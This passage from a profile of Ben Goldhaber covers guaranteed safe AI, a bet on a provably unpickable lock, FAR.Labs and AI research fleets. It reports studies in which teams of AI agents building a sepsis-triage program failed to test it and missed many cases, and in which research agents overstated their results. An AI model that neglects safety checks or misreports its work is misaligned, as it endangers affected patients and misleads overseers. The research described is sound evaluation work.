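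Omohundro then suggested that people could require the network to write a simpler program and prove that the program is safe, rather than prove anything about the network itself. The commenter thought this would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if applied to every dangerous use of AI. Better theorem provers have since strengthened Omohundro's argument where the task is to write software. They help much less with tasks that nobody knows how to specify, or that only a large network can do well.

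Someone else estimated that the whole agenda would take at least five to ten years of effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI. The main delay would come from changing people's habits and replacing physical infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that the human response was "the great unknown".

### The bet on the lock

Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that some of the 14 projects would fail. He singled out the unpickable lock as a "beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach and predicted that nobody would attempt it or the attempt would fail. Goldhaber took the bet in the second half of 2024, staking $1,000 against $10,000.

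Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a mechanical lock design with a formal proof that it can't be picked and made at least three consistent copies. If the lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it, for example at the hacker conference Defcon. Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and all fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each man gives half his stake to charity.

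Goldhaber questioned the need for three copies, since a single prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock someone could make only once wasn't practical, and that a contestant might damage it, and Goldhaber agreed. The design must also allow at least 1,000 different keys, and contestants must be able to study it beforehand. Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, agreed to oversee the judging.

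The discussion showed how much a specification has to cover, even for a lock. One commenter asked whether picking would include using an electronic device shaped like a key, with pressure sensors and adjustable teeth. Another said that finding a sound definition was a large part of the challenge and that an arbiter should judge it afterwards. Most locks read and check the key in the same place, which pickers exploit. Omohundro suggested separating the two functions so that a picker could learn nothing about the correct pattern.

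At these stakes, leaving aside the charity outcome, Goldhaber breaks even with a one in 11 (about 9%) chance of winning. On average, he would gain $100 if his chance were 10% and lose $450 if it were 5%. He later told Hatfield-Dodds that his estimate had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and digital security to start in the previous six months, and none had. He didn't concede, since he was still unsure how much AI could speed things up.

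By early December 2026 neither man appeared to have announced a result, and there was no public sign of a verified lock. With less than a month left, Hatfield-Dodds is very likely to win. If he wins because nobody tried, the result will be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible, but it will count against Goldhaber's expectation that people would soon want to take on projects like this.

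### GS AI in 2025 and 2026

When a critic called GS AI "vaporware" in early 2025, Goldhaber objected that the paper was less than a year old and that several of its supporters had always planned to do conceptual work first and wait for better AI tools. He admitted that there were no compelling demonstrations yet. Dougherty, an early supporter, had asked in July 2024 for a roadmap detailed enough to show how many people each task would need. He liked GS AI for its "swiss cheese" outlook, in which several imperfect layers of protection make up for one another's weaknesses.

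In March 2025, researchers and funders met in San Francisco for a two-day Guaranteed Safe AI Summit to identify what was holding the field back. Seven of the nine listed speakers had co-written the 2024 paper, so the approach still depended heavily on its founders.

Its largest test has been Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One part develops mathematics and software for building world models and specifications. The mathematics matters because experts in different fields need to build parts of a model separately and then join them. According to *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), a mathematician's account, a new theory of how systems fit together seemed likely to play a big role. The mathematician had helped inspire that theory and was torn about whether to pursue such powerful mathematics.

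Another part was to develop the machine learning. ARIA planned to pay up to five teams to prepare proposals, then give a single nonprofit £18 million to do the work, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple cancelled the final selection shortly before applications closed. He told ARIA (2025) that he would probably have chosen no winner, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. Goldhaber and Omohundro had reasoned the same way when they advised people to prepare for future tools.

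ARIA put more effort into the mathematics and software instead. In 2026 it also moved the programme's applied work towards cybersecurity, according to an ARIA update. Earlier plans had included energy networks and clinical trials. Ammann, who had coordinated the 2024 paper with Goldhaber, is now programme director and wrote the second version of the programme's thesis. The programme is still running, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists its funding as open.

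Cybersecurity is a natural place to start an oil spot, because people can often state what secure software must not do. Work on energy networks and clinical trials would have tested whether the method works when the world model has to include weather, patients or human behaviour. There is still little evidence either way.

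## Organising research: FAR.Labs, AI research fleets and the FLF fellowship

While Goldhaber was coordinating the guaranteed safe AI paper, his main job was running an office. Since 2023, he has mostly helped other people do research rather than doing it himself.

### FAR.Labs

FAR.AI opened FAR.Labs in March 2023 and advertised for a director that spring. The advertisement, *Director of FAR Labs* (2023), described FAR.Labs as an accelerator for early-stage research organisations and individuals, using about a quarter of FAR.AI's budget. About 30 people already worked there, including FAR.AI's own staff. The director would oversee applications, refine the membership criteria and organise events, and might also have to manage suppliers, fix the video conferencing and help with printing and meals.

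Goldhaber opened applications to the wider field that September with *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*. Members got private offices or desks, catered food and a gym. He wanted the office to free them from distractions and hoped good conversations there would lead to collaborations.

Applicants had to be working on technical AI safety, AI governance, or something related such as advocacy or fundraising. Goldhaber gave organisations priority over individuals. Most existing members came from four "anchor" organisations. He hoped to add one to three more, and perhaps a handful of independent researchers, for a total of 40 to 50 people.

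By December 2023 FAR.Labs had 40 active members, according to FAR.AI's overview *What's New at FAR.AI*. They included staff of AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, and MATS, which trains new safety researchers. FAR.AI had about 12 full-time staff, so its employees may have made up more than a quarter of the membership. The office held short talks, workshops and a weekly seminar with outside speakers. Goldhaber also planned training for 2024 on building and managing research teams.

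Members' dues were meant to cover the running costs, while grants paid for programmes, visitors and workshops. In September 2023 the office was breaking even or making a slight loss. According to Good Ventures' grant pages, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, first gave FAR.Labs $280,000 and later $1.7 million over three years. The later grant is about $567,000 a year, or roughly $14,000 per member per year for 40 members.

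The larger grant shows that a funder familiar with the office thought it worth supporting, but it doesn't show that members did better research there. FAR.AI had produced 13 papers by the end of 2023, but those came from its own research programme, which began before the office opened. In January 2025, Manifold's *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025), a proposal for a similar space in San Francisco, called FAR Labs and two other Berkeley venues "fantastic for bringing people together". But Manifold was addressing a team at Open Philanthropy, so it had a reason to speak well of coworking spaces that Open Philanthropy already funded.

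A better test would compare members with similar researchers who applied and didn't get a place, or count the projects that began because two members met at lunch. Without such a test, the effect of the office is hard to separate from the quality of the people it admitted.

### The argument for research fleets

In January 2025, near the end of his time at FAR.Labs, Goldhaber and the AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland published *Building AI Research Fleets*, about how researchers should organise work done by AI. It argues against expecting an "AI scientist" that simply takes over a researcher's job.

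They point out that new technology rarely replaces workers one for one. Factory owners broke the craftsman's work into specialised, repeatable tasks and arranged them along an assembly line. Trading firms similarly divided the trader's job among bots, engineers, quantitative analysts and other specialists. Assembly lines also required new kinds of quality control and training, and trading firms needed new ways to manage risk.

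Goldhaber and Hoogland think research has reached a similar point. They call it an "institutional overhang", meaning that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to organise around its weaknesses. If an AI system can run 100 experiments overnight but makes a serious mistake in 20 of them, a laboratory with no good way to find those 20 can't rely on the other 80. A better way of checking might help the laboratory more than a slightly better model.

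Goldhaber and Hoogland instead propose a fleet of specialised AI agents that review literature, prove theorems, run experiments and analyse results. The agents leading projects would report to a human researcher and ask for guidance, so every researcher would become a kind of manager. The fleet might run thousands of slight variations on an idea, nearly all of which would fail. They accept that this looks wasteful, but compare it with early container shipping, which transformed trade even though containers were sent half-empty.

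The comparison with factories and trading is weakest on feedback. A factory can measure a part as it comes off the line, and a trading firm soon knows whether it made money, but it may take years to find out whether an idea in AI safety was right. A fleet that tries 1,000 ideas still needs a way to tell which one is worth keeping.

Their practical advice is more cautious than their vision. Individuals should spend time each week automating part of their work and try different tools, but keep reading things people wrote before 2023 so that they can still recognise good work. Organisations should write thorough documentation, keep code and notes where AI can use them, put one person in charge of automation and use early mistakes to improve their checks. For the field as a whole, the pair recommend studying past waves of automation, sharing the results of experiments and forming trusted groups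 to filter out exaggerated claims. They advise everyone to start from existing workflows instead of designing an ideal system and working backwards.

One commenter liked the general direction but was nervous about the word "fleets" because it implies a particular architecture. Much of the automation in finance is ordinary tools and plug-ins, and the commenter expected AI safety research to use a similarly "eccentric and complex mix". This is a fair criticism of the vision, but the advice about documentation and checking would be useful with almost any architecture.

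Another comment on the post describes what an academic got from a single model. The academic pasted a draft paper into Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked how the research could be extended. The model usually produced useless ideas, but this time it described the larger vision that had motivated the paper, which was not explicit in the draft. The academic thought none of the graduate students on the project had seen that vision as clearly.

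### Do teams of agents behave as well as one?

Another commenter argued that safety researchers would have to align whole fleets, not just individual agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to worry about this. The study compared one AI agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the job among eight coders, who each wrote one part of a program.

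One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety goal. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be

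(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up for savings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and one to five points for two less capable models.

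The pattern changed in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team will do well on one task because it did well on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing sepsis cases and try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage across the models from 24 points to four. However, the AI model that labelled the behaviours had information about how each run had ended, which could have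 biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The explanation was weaker for the recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety, and a group chat helped only some teams. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to give one coder responsibility for overall safety and permission to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. It worked nearly as well on the recommender, except with Opus 4.6, where an eight-point gap remained.

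These results support Goldhaber and Hoogland's main claim, because the same model behaved very differently depending on how people organised it. They also reveal a danger in the kind of fleet the pair imagined, since agents that each look after their own speciality may all fail to check whether the whole project is safe. Goldhaber and Hoogland advised putting one person in charge of automation, which comes close to solving this, but that person's job was to get AI working in the organisation, not to answer for the safety of what it produced.

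The experiments used only Claude models, and the main experiments involved building small programs under goals designed to conflict. A research fleet's conflicts might be milder or harder to notice. In a separate test on consulting proposals, teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 also did worse on ethics than a single agent, and an independent ethics lead corrected this. The gap was smaller for most of the other models.

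### Are institutions really the bottleneck?

The idea of an institutional overhang also assumes that models can already do more research than laboratories know how to use. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that suggests a limit to what models can do. Agents had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, the best agent achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The agents also overstated their results, so a laboratory would need to check their reports as well as their experiments.

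The test covered only one technique, and the agents worked independently, so it can't show what they would have achieved in a well-organised fleet with a human choosing between their ideas. Still, better management would have to help enormously to close a gap of 85%. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies, arguing that agents can now make progress where success is easy to verify, but that in much of AI research it isn't.

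Goldhaber and Hoogland's argument is therefore strongest for work that people can check, such as engineering and running experiments. For inventing new methods, the models themselves still seem to be a large part of the bottleneck. That may change quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for the evaluator METR that models were advancing fast on work relevant to AI research. A laboratory that waits until models can do everything will have little practice managing them, which is a good reason to follow the pair's advice even if their diagnosis is only partly right.

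### The fellowship on AI for human reasoning

At the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), Goldhaber moved from supporting researchers to supporting people who build tools for reasoning. The foundation's 2025 fellowship ran for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October, and paid each fellow $25,000 to $50,000. Fellows could use a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. On its application page, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, the foundation invited entrepreneurs, people early in their careers and established professionals to apply. Its announcement doesn't name a director, so it is uncertain how much of the programme Goldhaber ran.

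The Future of Life Foundation worried that AI would change the world so quickly that leaders would misunderstand what was happening or fail to act together. Either could lead to catastrophe, whether AI progress was gradual or sudden. Better tools might help people follow events, make decisions they would stand by and coordinate with others. The foundation hoped this would calm races between AI developers and stop small, well-organised groups from exploiting everyone else.

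For a tool to reduce existential risk in this way, it has to work, the right people have to use it, and it has to change what they do. The last step is especially hard in a race between two companies, where neither will slow down unless it trusts the other to do the same. A tool that helps rivals check each other's promises might solve this, as Goldhaber had hoped safety guarantees would, but one that explains the danger won't. Tools for coordination could also help the small groups FLF was worried about, since fewer people in them have to agree.

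Fellows were expected to produce plans and prototypes and then present them to possible funders, including FLF, which was also open to helping some of them start organisations. In early 2026 someone apparently on FLF's staff wrote in a reply on Forethought's newsletter that several projects were continuing, several with the foundation's support. FLF was undecided about running more fellowships. The continuing projects are a reasonable early result for an incubator, but FLF's support for projects it started is much weaker evidence than regular use by people outside it.

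### Looking for communities that reason better

Six weeks after the fellowship ended, Goldhaber posted *Are there examples of communities where AI is making epistemics better now?* on LessWrong, asking readers for groups that had built AI into how they settled questions or made decisions. He imagined a chat server where a language model adjudicated disputes, or a forum where bots added evidence and made the best case for each argument.

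Goldhaber could think of two near-examples. On the social network X, people asked the chatbot Grok to settle factual disagreements, and bots had begun writing Community Notes, the corrections that appear under misleading posts. Some bloggers, including the economist Tyler Cowen, were linking to AI-written research reports to support their claims. But X was a platform rather than a community, and Goldhaber was only half sure that the bloggers still counted as a community.

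Goldhaber focused on communities because most members aren't paid to take part, so they have little reason to keep using a tool that doesn't help. He thought forecasters were the likeliest early adopters, but said adoption by geologists would impress him more than adoption by AI researchers, who might use a tool just because AI excited them. He half-jokingly proposed a "Where are We Going to Go to Lunch" benchmark to test whether a tool could solve a real coordination problem and whether people wanted to use it, and offered to pay someone to build it.

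Adoption is a better test of whether people like a tool than of whether it improves their beliefs. Goldhaber noted that people on X also used Grok to mock opponents who were wrong. A community could adopt a chatbot enthusiastically and become more confident without becoming more accurate. Forecasters would be a good group to study, partly because they score their predictions and so could compare their accuracy with and without AI.

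The question had received no answers by February 2026. This is only slight evidence that such communities were rare, because the question attracted little attention. It had 18 points on the forum a few weeks after he posted it, while another of his posts from the same month had 206.

### The 2026 competition

In June 2026, Oliver Sourbut and Josh Jacobson's *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* announced an FLF competition for ways of using AI to build reliable collections of knowledge that other people could check and extend. The foundation set aside about $200,000, and most prizes were to be between $5,000 and $50,000. Entries were due by 19 July.

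For their test case, entrants could help people work through the disputed origins of Covid-19, examine why physicists are confident that the Large Hadron Collider won't create a dangerous black hole, or investigate whether eggs are healthy. The Covid-19 question is bitterly contested, while the collider question is essentially settled. Part of the difficulty with eggs is deciding what to ask, since the answer may vary from person to person.

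The Covid case shows why FLF wanted tools that expose the structure of an argument. Six analysts had used Bayesian methods, which update the odds of a theory as evidence comes in, and their answers spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Disagreements can grow this large because the method multiplies together the strengths of independent pieces of evidence. If two people disagree by a factor of 200 about each of ten pieces, their final odds differ by a factor of 200¹⁰, or about 10²³. A reader who sees only the final odds can't tell which judgments caused the disagreement.

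Sourbut and Jacobson divided the work into collecting sources, recording how claims depend on one another and assessing what to believe. They argued that good investigations are usually limited more by time and diligence than by brilliant insight, so they suit AI. *A Full Epistemic Stack*, which sets out the larger plan, similarly proposes combining cheap clerical work by language models with occasional human judgment. One weakness of the plan, shared with the 2019 amplification experiment, is that whoever selects the evidence can influence the judge.

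FLF planned to use the resulting tools to help set its own strategy, and thought they could affect how it spent millions of dollars a year. This would be the kind of practical test Goldhaber had wanted, although FLF, like his AI researchers, was already enthusiastic about the technology.

The announcement thanks Goldhaber for contributions and feedback and describes him as "formerly FLF", so he had left the foundation by 4 June 2026 and his FAR.AI profile, *Ben Goldhaber*, is out of date.
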